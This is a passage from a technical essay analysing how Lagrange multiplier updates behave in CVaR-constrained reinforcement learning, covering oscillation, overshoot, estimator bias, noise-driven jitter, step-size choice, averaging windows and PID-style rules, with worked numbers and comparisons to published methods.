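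*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) derives the continuous-time counterpart for a problem with one variable and one constraint. The condition for oscillation has the same form, but the continuous system never diverges as long as there is some friction. The upper limit in the discrete model comes from delay, because the policy update in iteration k uses λₖ, which does not yet include the violation measured in that iteration.

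CPPO has this delay because it updates the policy first and the multiplier last. If the code updates λ first, as in the PPO-Lagrangian loop described earlier, the policy responds to λₖ₊₁. For h = 0.1, oscillation then begins at almost the same point, bK_I = 0.0026 instead of 0.0025. However, the swings shrink by √(1 − h) per iteration whatever the step size, and the loop diverges only when bK_I exceeds 4 − 2h, or 3.8. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a similar result for other two-player problems, a proof that in a class of games without friction, alternating updates stay bounded where simultaneous ones diverge. The limit of 3.8 is optimistic, though, because a cost critic that needs several iterations to catch up with the policy brings delay back into the loop.

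### Overshoot after an unsafe start

Training often begins with λ at zero, and only measured violations can raise it. For λ to reach λ*, the signals must add up to λ*/K_I, whatever the task or the shape of the cost distribution. With λ* = 4 and K_I = 0.01, the total is 400, which could be 20 iterations with the cost 20 above the limit. If the cost is still above the limit when λ reaches λ*, λ keeps rising.

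This example uses the model to calculate how far the multiplier overshoots when b = 0.5, h = 0.1 and λ* = 4. It starts from a policy trained without a constraint, whose CVaR is 20 above the limit, and assumes that the signal is exact.

| K_I | Iterations above the limit at the start | Highest λ | Lowest CVaR relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45 | 4.3 | −1.0 |
| 0.04 | 14 | 7.2 | −7.8 |
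| 0.1 | 8 | 11.3 | −14.0 |

The smallest step size causes hardly any overshoot but leaves the policy unsafe for 45 iterations, or 2.25 million steps with batches of 50 episodes and 1,000 steps per episode. The largest step size ends the first violation in eight iterations but drives λ to almost three times the value needed. Tail cost then falls far below the limit, and the agent gives up reward for more safety than the constraint requires.

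Sohrabi and colleagues found the same kind of overshoot in a network-pruning experiment where the signal was exact. They trained an image classifier under a limit on the share of its weights that could be active, a number the code can compute without sampling. With the standard update and a limit of 30%, the network started almost fully dense and finished at about 16%, with a training accuracy of 95.9%. A rule with an added proportional term finished at the limit and reached 97.4%. The overshoot was 17 percentage points for a limit of 50% but 0.9 points for a limit of 10%, so it does not simply grow with the distance from the start to the limit.

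*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes early cost spikes and swings of λ to the large gap between the first policies' costs and the limit. In its tests on two tasks, PPO with the standard update violated the constraint during 68% and 81% of training, and the average cost varied a good deal across the five seeds.

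When the policy starts out safe, however, a larger step size reduces the first violation, because λ rises faster. An untrained robot, for example, may barely move and incur little cost, which then rises through the limit as the robot learns. In the model, this corresponds to starting exactly on the limit with λ at zero. The first peak above the limit is then 13.4 for K_I = 0.01, 9.8 for 0.04 and 7.7 for 0.1.

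This may be why Stooke and colleagues, whose agents started from random parameters, saw cost oscillations become shorter and smaller, then disappear, as they raised K_I. Their algorithm also updates λ before the policy, the order in which a large step size does not weaken the damping. But the final reward fell at large K_I. They attributed this drop to the multiplier. At K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes of 0 and 1 during the first 500 iterations, so the objective kept switching between reward and safety even though the cost curve looked steady.

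Oscillation during training does not always spoil the final policy. In Spoor and colleagues' tests, the standard update matched the best fixed multiplier on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others, which they attributed to the different path that learning took. A violation halfway through training may not matter much for an agent that learns in a simulator, but it does for one that learns on real equipment. Oscillation also matters for any run that stops after a fixed number of steps, because the run can end anywhere in the cycle.

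### Where a biased signal settles

Now let the estimate have a constant bias. The multiplier stops moving on average only when the measured violation averages zero, so

$$y + \text{bias} = 0.$$

The sorting estimate for 50 exponential costs is 0.9 too low at ε = 0.1. The loop therefore settles with a true CVaR 0.9 above the limit, even though the estimate in the training log equals the limit. At ε = 0.02, the excess is 4.1. The step size K_I does not appear in the equation, so changing it does not remove the error. Lowering d by the size of the bias would cancel the error, but that size is unknown.

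A bias that varies over the cycle is harder to correct than a constant one. During large swings, CPPO's lagging threshold η makes the average signal too high, which keeps λ higher and the average CVaR lower. As the swings die out, this bias fades and CVaR gradually rises again, even though the task hasn't changed.

Even with an unbiased signal, a steady error remains when λ* moves. As the agent gets better at its task, risky behaviour may earn more reward and so require a larger penalty to deter it. If λ* rises by v per iteration, λ can rise at the same rate only if K_I·y = v, which keeps the policy's CVaR v/K_I above the limit. For v = 0.02, the excess is 2.0 at K_I = 0.01 and 0.2 at K_I = 0.1. The excess at the smaller step size is more than twice the bias of the sorting estimate at ε = 0.1, and it appears in the log as a persistent violation.

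### How noise becomes jitter

Noise in the signal never reaches the policy directly. Each batch adds K_I times its error to λ, and the policy follows λ. If the errors nₖ are independent from batch to batch, with standard deviation s, the equation for y becomes

$$y_{k+2} = (2-h)\,y_{k+1} - (1-h+bK_I)\,y_k - bK_I\,n_k.$$

This is a second-order autoregression, a standard object in time-series analysis. If its coefficients are φ₁ and φ₂ and its noise term has variance σ², the long-run variance is

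$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\varphi_2)}{(1+\varphi_2)\,\big[(1-\varphi_2)^2-\varphi_1^2\big]}.$$

Here φ₁ = 2 − h, φ₂ = −(1 − h + bK_I) and σ = bK_I·s. The square bracket simplifies to bK_I(4 − 2h + bK_I), which cancels one factor of bK_I and leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = s^2\,\frac{bK_I\,(2-h+bK_I)}{(h-bK_I)\,(4-2h+bK_I)}.$$

When h is small and bK_I is well below h, this is close to s²·bK_I/(2h). Jitter in the true CVaR is then proportional to s and to the square root of the step size. As bK_I approaches h, the factor h − bK_I in the denominator goes to zero and the jitter grows without limit. The table uses h = 0.1, with s = 6.0 for the CVaR of the worst 10% and s = 1.4 for mean cost, both from batches of 50 exponential costs.

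| bK_I | Period in iterations | Size of a swing after one period | Jitter, CVaR constraint | Jitter, mean constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | none | – | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 120 | 0.3% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 45 | 15% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 49% | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.09 | 21 | 90% | 12.9 | 3.0 |

At bK_I = 0.005 the loop oscillates according to the formula, but each swing decays almost completely within one period, and the loop mostly drifts slowly around the limit by about 1.0. At 0.05, half of each swing survives into the next cycle and noise keeps starting new swings, so an irregular oscillation persists with a period of about 28 iterations. A run of ten million steps, in batches of 50,000, would show about seven cycles.

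A mean constraint at bK_I = 0.05 has the same jitter as a CVaR constraint at bK_I = 0.005. With the same number of episodes and loop gain, a setting that keeps the average cost within about 1 of its limit therefore lets the tail cost vary by more than 4. The gap can be wider in practice because b tends to be larger for CVaR.

Most of the difference is not visible in the training log, which shows the measured CVaR. The variance of the measured CVaR is the variance of the true CVaR plus s². For s = 6.0, the standard deviation of the measured CVaR is 6.1 at bK_I = 0.005 and 7.4 at 0.05. The second curve therefore looks only slightly more scattered than the first, although the true CVaR varies more than four times as much.

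Jitter also limits how rare violations can become. In the model, y averages zero once the loop has settled, so the true CVaR is above the limit in roughly half of all iterations at any step size. A smaller K_I reduces the size of these violations but not their frequency. If y is roughly normal and the jitter is 4.3, about one iteration in six exceeds the limit by more than 4.3. The violation rates of 68% and 81% that Zhang and colleagues measured are too high for symmetric jitter alone to explain. A slow descent from an unsafe start or a rising λ* would explain the excess, and both also occur with a mean constraint.

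The multiplier also jitters. With b = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.24 at K_I = 0.01 and 2.0 at K_I = 0.1. If λ* is 4, a downward fluctuation of two standard deviations at the larger step size takes λ to zero.

Updating λ before the policy helps only a little at small step sizes. The jitter is then

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{bK_I\,(2-h)}{h\,(4-2h-bK_I)}},$$

which for the CVaR constraint gives 0.9 instead of 1.0 at bK_I = 0.005, and 3.0 instead of 4.3 at 0.05. The change of order removes one iteration of delay, but every batch still adds the same error to λ.

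### What the model leaves out

The linear model lets λ go negative, but the real update clips it at zero. After a large overshoot, λ hits that floor and the loop no longer follows the linear equations. In the example with K_I = 0.1, this happens after about 20 iterations. The floor also makes the update non-smooth. *PPO-EAL* (2026), a constrained version of PPO for robot control, adds a term that penalises the rate of change of the cost, on the grounds that the non-smooth max operator could itself cause oscillation.

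The model assumes that a λ ten units too high lowers CVaR ten times as fast as a λ one unit too high, but PPO's clipping may prevent the policy from changing that quickly. This makes the drop below the limit milder, but it can also lengthen the unsafe period at the start, when λ is still rising with each violation. CPPO's tail penalty is not clipped, so it fits the linear assumption better.

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, shrinks both b and h by a factor of 1 + λ* near the equilibrium. The threshold for divergence, K_I = h/b, does not change, but the threshold for oscillation, K_I = h²/(4b), shrinks by the same factor. A task with λ* = 4 therefore starts to oscillate at a fifth of the step size it would tolerate without the division. Further from the equilibrium, the weight on cost can never exceed one, so once λ is large, raising it more barely changes the policy,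 but λ still takes just as long to come down.

Neither b nor s stays constant during training. For exponential costs, s is about 18% of the CVaR, so the signal is noisiest when the policy is most dangerous. Letting s scale with the CVaR raises the variance of y by about 2% at bK_I = 0.05 and by 18% at 0.09. The response b can change far more abruptly. If no episode in a CPPO batch exceeds η, the tail penalty has no gradient, so b is zero for that iteration however large λ is.

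The variance formula holds for any independent errors with finite variance, but it doesn't account for asymmetry. Because the errors of a CVaR estimate are skewed, λ tends to drift down over many batches and jump up after a rare bad one, so the policy spends long stretches under too light a penalty. For the Pareto costs of the previous section, s is infinite, so the model gives no finite value for the jitter at any step size.

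## Choosing step sizes and averaging windows

A small step size K_I keeps jitter low but leaves an unsafe policy in place for longer. Algorithms studied in convergence theory resolve this tradeoff by shrinking K_I throughout training. PPO implementations usually keep K_I constant and reduce noise with larger batches, less frequent multiplier updates or averages over past signals.

### Three timescales

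Chow and colleagues prove convergence for an algorithm with separate, shrinking step sizes K_η for the threshold η, K_θ for the policy θ and K_I for the multiplier λ. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that its variable can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, which keeps the accumulated noise finite. The ratios K_I/K_θ and K_θ/K_η must also go to zero. Step sizes proportional to k^−0.6 for η, k^−0.8 for θ and 1/k for λ meet all these conditions.

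Separating the timescales makes it possible to analyse one variable at a time. On the fast timescale of η, the policy and λ barely move, so η settles at the VaR of the current policy. The policy then improves, with η already at its VaR, until it reaches a local optimum for the current λ. λ moves so slowly that each of its updates is based on a policy that has already adapted to its current value. This removes the lag between λ and the policy that caused the oscillations in the linear model.

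With probability one, the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem, which can be a poor one. In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, a buyer watches a fluctuating price and decides when to accept it, with a limit of 3 on the CVaR of the worst 5% of costs. Their policy gradient algorithm reached a CVaR of 2.00 and a mean cost of 2.00. An actor-critic version, which also learns value estimates, reached a CVaR of 2.15 and a mean cost of 1.33. Both CVaRs were well below the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optimality, but the policy gradient algorithm's mean cost was 50% higher.

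The guarantee also has little bearing on a run of ordinary length. With the example schedule, K_I/K_θ is still 35% of its starting value after 200 iterations, which is ten million environment steps at 50 episodes of 1,000 steps per batch. Shrinking step sizes can also stall λ. In the earlier example, a constant K_I of 0.01 and a cost 20 above the limit took λ to 4 in 20 iterations. With a step size of 0.01/k at iteration k, this would take about 270 million iterations, because the sum of 1/k grows only logarithmically.

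### Noise with zero mean, bias that vanishes

Chow and colleagues' proof allows noisy updates, provided the noise averages to zero. Their estimates meet this condition with any number of episodes per batch, because η comes from earlier batches. The remaining error comes from η and disappears as η converges to VaR.

Prashanth outlines a similar proof for two algorithms. One runs a single episode per iteration and adds a fourth timescale, between those of the threshold and the policy, for its running CVaR estimate. The other computes a new CVaR estimate from each batch. Its batches must grow, for example in proportion to a power of the iteration number, because the bias of the estimates would never vanish with a constant batch size.

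Prashanth's update for the threshold η also omits the factor λ. In CPPO and in Chow and colleagues' algorithm, this factor stops η whenever λ is zero, although η should move faster than the other variables. Without the factor, η keeps tracking VaR while the constraint is inactive. When λ is positive, the factor doesn't change where η settles.

Neither work tests the noise levels of a PPO batch. Prashanth reports no experiments. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 episodes per update for the buyer and a million for a second problem, in which a website chooses advertisements. The worst 5% of 500,000 episodes is 25,000, compared with five episodes in the worst 10% of a PPO batch of 50.

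### Where PPO departs from the theory

PPO with a constant K_I breaks several of these conditions. It takes many clipped steps on the same batch, so its policy update is not an unbiased gradient step, and its batches do not grow. It also relies on learned value estimates. Even for Chow and colleagues' actor-critic algorithms, the proof assumes states are sampled from a discounted distribution, which running the policy does not produce by itself. Because the step size is constant, noise keeps entering λ at the same rate, so the loop can at best fluctuate around a solution.

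Unlike shrinking steps, constant steps can follow a moving target. When λ* rises by v per iteration, the resulting excess is v/K_I, which would grow without bound as the steps shrank. For v = 0.02 and the running example of the linear model (h = 0.1, b = 0.5, s = 6.0), the sum of the squared excess and the jitter variance is smallest at K_I ≈ 0.02, where the excess is 1.0 and the jitter is 1.4. If s were 1.4, the noise level for the mean cost, and everything else stayed the same, the best step would be about 0.045.

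The linear model also has a counterpart to timescale separation. When K_I is small, the policy stays close to its settled response to λ, and each iteration removes a fraction bK_I/h of any deviation. The loop therefore needs about

$$T = \frac{h}{bK_I}$$

iterations to correct 63% of an error, while the policy alone needs about 1/h. Separation means that T is much larger than 1/h, or that bK_I is much smaller than h². The loop starts to oscillate at bK_I = h²/4, where T is four times 1/h.

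### Wrapping the updates around a standard learner

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* presents a method closer to PPO practice. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. With λ and the threshold fixed, the penalised problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so PPO can serve as a black-box solver. The method then updates λ and the threshold with constant step sizes.

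Its convergence theorem permits a single episode per update, but assumes that PPO returns a nearly optimal policy each time, with a bounded effect on the gradients. The error from this imperfect optimization leaves a minimum error in the final result, proportional to its square root, which no choice of step size can remove. Above that minimum, the bound on the number of iterations grows as the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the target error multiplies the bound by 256. Each iteration includes a PPO training run.

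The scheme can work when training is long. In experiments on four navigation tasks, with 5 to 10 million steps each, the final policies had zero cost over the last ten evaluation episodes. On three of the four tasks, they earned less reward than unconstrained PPO, for example 2.6 instead of 24.3 on a button-pressing task. On the velocity tasks, λ and the threshold fluctuated around stable values once both step sizes had been tuned.

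This method, though, applies CVaR to the values at individual time steps rather than to episode totals. A 1,000-step episode supplies 1,000 values, so the tail estimate should be less noisy than one based on a single total per episode, even if the values are correlated. Stable multipliers here are therefore weak evidence that the multiplier would be stable under a constraint on episode cost. A policy could also keep its worst time steps within the limit and still accumulate a high total.

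### Guarantees for the final policy

The theorem on optimized certainty equivalents applies to a policy drawn at random from all iterations. Older guarantees for Lagrangian methods usually apply to a similar random mixture, in which policies that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset policies that violate it. Engineers normally deploy the last policy, which can be unsafe if training oscillates.

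Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the final policy itself converges. They modify the standard scheme by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy, which gives each λ a unique best response, and by shrinking λ by a small fraction at every update, which adds damping. On a problem with two actions and one constraint, their method converged while a standard method kept oscillating.

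Their analysis also puts a value on extra policy updates between multiplier updates. Let δ be the target error and n the number of policy updates per multiplier update. If the first policy is already nearly optimal for the initial λ, the total number of policy gradient evaluations grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\delta^{-(2+3/2^{n})}.$$

Halving the error then takes 11 times as many evaluations for n = 1, 6.7 times for n = 2 and 5.2 times for n = 3, approaching 4 times as n grows. Most of the benefit comes from the second and third updates. Without a well-trained first policy, n = 1 requires 32 times as many evaluations and a multiplier step 16 times smaller.

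These theorems cover constraints on expected values, and the main ones assume exact evaluation of every policy. The rates that Lu and colleagues collect from earlier work aren't stated for CVaR either. A partial extension to CVaR looks possible because, for a fixed η, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is an expected value, provided the policy can observe the cost accumulated so far. But η must also be learned, and their argument covers only the policy and λ.

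After its last multiplier update, the algorithm freezes λ and trains a policy against the frozen value. This step could carry over to PPO as a heuristic. In the version without shrinkage, the frozen value is the average of λ over the whole run. Averaging λ after the updates end adds no delay to the loop, but nothing corrects any error left in the frozen value. In the running example, a frozen λ that is 0.1 too low leaves the CVaR 0.5 above the limit.

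### How many episodes the loop needs

For small K_I, the jitter formula of the linear model simplifies to

$$\text{jitter} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{2T}}.$$

Because s² is roughly proportional to 1/N, the jitter depends on the product NT, the number of episodes the loop uses to correct an error. With the exponential costs of the earlier sections, s²N is about 1,800 for the worst 10% and 100 for the mean. Keeping the jitter at 1.0 therefore takes about 900 episodes per correction time under the CVaR constraint and 50 under the mean constraint. For the worst 2%, it takes about 4,000 episodes, so a run of ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, contains only two and a half correction times.

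This gives a way to choose K_I. We can measure b/h, the drop in settled CVaR per unit of λ, from a few runs with fixed multipliers. With N = 50, a correction time of 900 episodes is T = 18 iterations, so if b/h = 5, K_I = 1/(5 × 18) ≈ 0.011. Because b/h varied widely in Spoor and colleagues' runs, a K_I copied from another task can be wrong by an order of magnitude.

Batch size has little effect on jitter if NT stays the same, but it affects bias. When episode costs are exponentially distributed, the mean of the worst 10% is too low by 2.0 on average with 20 episodes per batch, and by 0.9 with 50. Importance sampling could reduce the number of episodes needed by sampling high-cost episodes more often and correcting for this with weights. Prashanth describes such a scheme, but it approximates the episode probabilities, and he does not prove that it converges.

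### Exponential averages

An exponential average replaces the latest signal with

$$m_k = \rho\,m_{k-1} + (1-\rho)\,(\hat\rho_k - d),$$

where ρ, without a hat, is the weight on the past. If the errors are independent between batches, the variance of mₖ is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) times that of a single signal. For ρ = 0.9, this is 19 times smaller. The standard deviation falls from 6.0 to 1.4, the same as for mean cost without averaging.

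The average also delays the signal. With mₖ in the multiplier update, the solutions yₖ = zᵏ of the linear model satisfy

$$(z-1+h)(z-1)(z-\rho) + bK_I(1-\rho)\,z = 0.$$

All solutions decay only if

$$bK_I < h\,\big(1-(1-h)\rho\big).$$

With h = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, averaging lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0.019. Raising K_I because the averaged signal looks smoother can therefore cause growing oscillations.

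Averaging the CVaR estimates has almost no effect on the true CVaR if K_I is unchanged. The integral update still sums all the errors, and averaging affects only their timing. Suppose one batch overestimates CVaR by 6 and K_I is 0.01. Without averaging, λ rises by an extra 0.06 at once. With ρ = 0.9, it rises by 0.006, then 0.0054, then 0.0049, and so on, for the same total of 0.06. About 65% of that total arrives within ten iterations, which is no slower than the policy can respond.

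The jitter variance, for small steps, is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx s^2\,\frac{bK_I}{2h}\cdot\frac{1}{1-bK_I/g},$$

where g is the stability limit on bK_I. Averaging leaves the first factor unchanged and, by lowering g, increases the second. The table gives the resulting jitter for s = 6.0 and h = 0.1.

| bK_I | Jitter without averaging | Jitter with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
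| 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.015 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.02 | 2.1 | unstable |

Averaging does make λ smoother from one iteration to the next. At K_I = 0.01, the typical change due to noise falls from 0.06 to 0.014. This could help where abrupt changes in the weight on cost disturb the policy update. Smoothing matters more in rules that respond directly to the latest signal, such as PID control.

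### Sliding windows and pooled batches

A sliding window pools the costs of recent episodes before sorting them, so it reduces bias as well as noise. The next table compares ways of using ten batches of 50 episodes with exponential costs, as in the running example. The last column shows K_I divided by the number of 50-episode batches per multiplier update, so that the step sizes are comparable.

| Signal for λ | Noise | Bias | Largest stable K_I per 50 episodes |
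|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch | 6.0 | −0.9 | 0.20 |
| Exponential average, ρ = 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.9 | 0.038 |
| Sliding window of ten batches | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.042 |
| One λ update per ten pooled batches | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.043 |
| Batches of 500 for both policy and λ | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

Updating λ after every batch from a sliding window gives nearly the same limit as updating it once per ten batches from the pooled episodes. The last row is worse because the policy also gets a tenth as many updates. A program that makes ten policy updates per multiplier update but uses only the latest batch for λ discards nine tenths of its cost data, and its jitter is about three times higher than with pooling at the same correction time in episodes.

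When the policy changes quickly, the pooled CVaR estimate lags behind the true value. It falls slowly after an improvement because the worst episodes in the window come mostly from the older, worse policies. Suppose episode costs are exponential and their mean halves from 20 to 10, so the true CVaR of the worst 10% drops from 66.1 to 33.0. A ten-batch window still gives about 53.9 after five new batches and 38.1 after nine, because the one remaining old batch supplies much of the tail. The estimate also rises slowly after a sudden deterioration. If the mean doubles from 10 to 20, the window gives 38.1 after the first new batch, while the true CVaR is already 66.1.

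*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses such a window in an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored past experience and changes its policy every two time steps. The policy changes too often to collect a batch from any single version, so the window has to mix data from many policies. The algorithm holds λ fixed for the first 100,000 time steps, then updates it at every step using the CVaR computed over the window.

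The window changes only when an episode ends. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the same signal therefore updates λ about 1,000 times in a row, and a step size of 0.0001 per time step acts like 0.1 per episode. Using this scheme in PPO therefore requires rescaling K_I. The paper does not give the window's length, so its results do not show how long a window should be.

With ε = 0.5, the algorithm had the lowest cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks. That value of ε sets a mild tail, since half of all episodes contribute to the estimate. In a comparison of several values of ε, smaller ones gave lower average costs, while ε = 1, which constrains the mean, often left the cost oscillating around or above the limit. This is partly because CVaR is never below the mean, so the same limit is stricter for CVaR and keeps the average cost further below it. The comparison does not show that λ was steadier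 at smaller values of ε.

### Adaptive step sizes

In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed adapting the policy's learning rate to the current multiplier λ, which serves a similar purpose to PPO-Lagrangian's division by 1 + λ. Both adjustments respond to the size of λ, and neither changes the noise in the CVaR signal.

Some implementations update λ with the Adam optimiser, which divides an exponential average of the signal by the signal's recent root-mean-square size. Near equilibrium this size is close to s, so a learning rate of a acts roughly like K_I = a/s. Switching from mean cost to CVaR raises s and so automatically lowers the effective step. As a result, jitter grows with the square root of s instead of s itself.

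Adam's usual setting for the exponential average is 0.9, so the tighter stability limit of bK_I < 0.019 applies to the effective step. Adam's rescaling also discards the size of a violation, so while the cost stays well above the limit, λ rises by about the step size a per iteration whether the excess is 2 or 20. With a = 0.01, λ takes 400 iterations to reach 4 in both cases, whereas the integral update with K_I = 0.01 takes 20 iterations when the excess is 20.

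Rare extreme batches cause another problem early in training. Suppose 49 signals have had a typical size of 6 and the next is 100. The root-mean-square size jumps to about 15, which cuts this step and the following ones by 60%. In a skewed CVaR signal, rare high estimates have to offset many low ones. Adam gives the high estimate less weight than the low ones before it, so λ tends to end up too low.

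## Adding proportional and derivative terms

The integral update responds to the running total of past signals, so λ stays high after the cost has started to fall. Stooke and colleagues' PID Lagrangian method adds a proportional term, which responds to the latest signal, and a derivative term, which responds to its latest rise. The name comes from proportional–integral–derivative control, a standard engineering technique. Both terms reduce oscillation and overshoot when the signal is mean cost, but they also pass each batch's noise directly into λ, which matters more when the signal is CVaR.

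### The PID rule

The algorithm starts with a running sum I of zero and a stored previous cost of zero. In each iteration, it takes these steps:

1. Receive the new cost estimate ρ̂ₖ.
2. Compute the signal Δ = ρ̂ₖ − d.
3. Compute the rise ∂ = (ρ̂ₖ − ρ̂ₖ₋₁)⁺, which is zero if the cost fell.
4. Update the running sum, I ← (I + Δ)⁺.
5. Set λ = (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)⁺.
6. Store ρ̂ₖ for the next iteration.

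With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the integral update. Suppose d = 30, K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.04 and K_D = 0.1. If I is 50 when the estimate rises from 33 to 36, then Δ = 6, ∂ = 3 and I becomes 56, so λ = 1.2 + 2.24 + 0.3 = 3.74. If the next estimate is 28, λ drops to −0.4 + 2.16 + 0 = 1.76. The integral term alone would have dropped only from 2.24 to 2.16.

In the spring analogy, the proportional term supplies friction. Stooke and colleagues show that it changes the friction matrix from A to

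$$A + K_P\,\nabla\rho\,\nabla\rho^{\top}.$$

The added matrix is never negative in any direction, so it can only increase the damping. It acts along the direction in which the policy changes the cost. The derivative term behaves like extra mass, which weakens both the friction and the spring. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may be prone to instability.

Some descriptions of PID add all three terms to the old λ instead of computing λ afresh. OmniSafe's documentation shows this additive form, but its code follows the original algorithm. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which limits the average compensation a customer-service agent gives out, also uses the additive form. Adding to the old λ integrates every term once more, so K_P acts as an integral gain, K_D acts as a proportional gain, and K_I multiplies a sum of sums. In the linear model, that double sum makes the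 loop unstable once K_I exceeds roughly (h + bK_D)K_P, so gains tuned for one form do not suit the other.

### Results on mean cost

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule on four Safety Gym tasks, with cost limits of 25 for a simple point robot, 50 for a car and 50 or 200 for a four-legged robot. They swept K_I over several orders of magnitude with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. On the four-legged robot's goal task, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and reward stayed relatively high for K_I below 10⁻¹. In all four tasks, the proportional term lowered the total violation over training for K_I below 10⁻¹, above which the integral term dominated.

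The proportional term also avoided the loss of reward that came with a large K_I. With K_I = 10⁻³, the weight on cost held fairly steady under proportional–integral (PI) control instead of jumping between 0 and 1, so the agent could learn from reward in every iteration. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot, with or without a proportional term. It also slowed the rise in cost when experimenters raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on one task and from 50 to 100 on another.

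Stooke and colleagues smoothed the signal in these runs. For the proportional term, they used an exponential average with a weight of 0.95 on the past. For the derivative term, they used a weight of 0.9 and took the difference over 15 iterations. Each batch held 13,312 steps, or about 13 complete episodes of 1,000 steps. That is adequate for a smoothed mean, but the worst 10% of 13 episodes is little more than one episode. They also scaled costs by 1/10, which anyone copying their gains has to take into account.

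### What the proportional term does to a CVaR signal

In the linear model, suppose λ is updated before the policy, as in the PID algorithm. The policy then responds to K_P times the current signal, which gives

$$y_{k+1} = (1-h')\,y_k - b\,(K_I I_k-\lambda^*) - bK_P\,n_k, \qquad h' = h + bK_P.$$

The proportional term replaces h by the larger h′, so deviations from the limit shrink faster. The earlier example of an unsafe start had CVaR 20 above the limit, b = 0.5, h = 0.1, λ* = 4 and an exact signal. With K_I = 0.04, the integral update took CVaR 7.8 below the limit. Adding K_P = 0.4 brings CVaR to within 1.0 of the limit after 14 iterations, and CVaR never falls below the limit.

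The last term of the equation is the price. A batch error nₖ changes λ by K_P·nₖ at once, whereas the integral term passes on only K_I·nₖ. The long-run variance of the true CVaR is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = s^2\,\frac{bK_I(2-h') + 2bK_P(bK_P+bK_I)}{h'\,(4-2h'-bK_I)}.$$

When K_I is close to zero, this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{(bK_P\,s)^2}{h'(2-h')}.$$

The table uses K_I = 0.04 and the exponential costs from the earlier sections. With these costs, s is 6.0 for the CVaR of the worst 10% and 1.4 for the mean.

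| K_P | Swing left after one period | Jitter in true CVaR | Noise K_P·s in λ, CVaR | Noise K_P·s in λ, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | no oscillation | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | no oscillation | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

A small proportional gain helps even when the signal is noisy. At K_P = 0.1 or 0.2, the oscillation almost disappears and the jitter in CVaR falls slightly. At K_P = 1, one of the values Stooke and colleagues used, the noise in λ is larger than λ* = 4. If the errors were normally distributed, λ would hit zero in about a quarter of iterations, even though the constraint is active.

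Such large swings also weaken the penalty in PPO-Lagrangian, because the weight on cost rises more and more slowly as λ grows. A constant λ of 4 gives cost a weight of 0.80. If λ alternates between 0 and 8, its average is still 4, but the average weight is 0.44.

Rare, very costly episodes can also make the policy safer than the limit requires when the code uses the same batch to update λ and the policy. Suppose again that 1% of episodes cost 500 and the rest cost nothing, with ε = 0.1, 50 episodes per batch and d = 50, so the policy is exactly on the limit. A costly episode's batch contains 1.49 costly episodes on average, including that one, so the batch's estimate averages 149 and its signal +99. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term adds an average of 9.9 to the penalty on costly episodes. If λ* is 4, the penalty is then too high even when the integral term is zero. CPPO avoids this because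 its policy update uses the λ from the previous batch, but the extra delay lowers the largest stable bK_P from about 1.9 to about 1.

A gain tuned on mean cost can also be too large for CVaR even without noise. If training only rescales an exponential cost distribution, b is about 11 times larger for the CVaR of the worst 10% than for the mean. A gain with bK_P = 0.2 under a mean constraint would then give 2.2 under a CVaR constraint, which is unstable in the linear model. Dividing K_P by 11 restores the original damping. The required λ* is 3.3 times smaller under the CVaR constraint, and with the reduced gain the noise in λ relative to λ* is only 1.3 times as high as under the mean constraint, so most of the problem comes from reusing the old gain.

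Stooke and colleagues partly remedy this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's, so that λ = 1 gives both objectives equal influence. On the point robot's goal task, learning was then nearly identical whether they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. In the rescaling example, this method would cancel one of the two factors of 3.3 in b, so K_P would have to be divided by 3.3 instead of 11. With CVaR, however, the length of the cost gradient is a noisy estimate from a few episodes.

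### νPI and the cost of smoothing

Sohrabi and colleagues' νPI is a PI rule with an adjustable exponential average ξ in its proportional term. In the notation used here,

$$\xi_k = \nu\,\xi_{k-1} + (1-\nu)\,\Delta_k,$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + K_I\,\Delta_k + K_P\,(\xi_k-\xi_{k-1}),$$

with negative values of λ set to zero. Choosing ν = 0 gives an ordinary PI rule. If the violation is shrinking fast enough, νPI lowers λ while the constraint is still violated. With an exact signal this prevents overshoot. With a noisy CVaR and ν = 0, one lucky batch looks the same as real progress.

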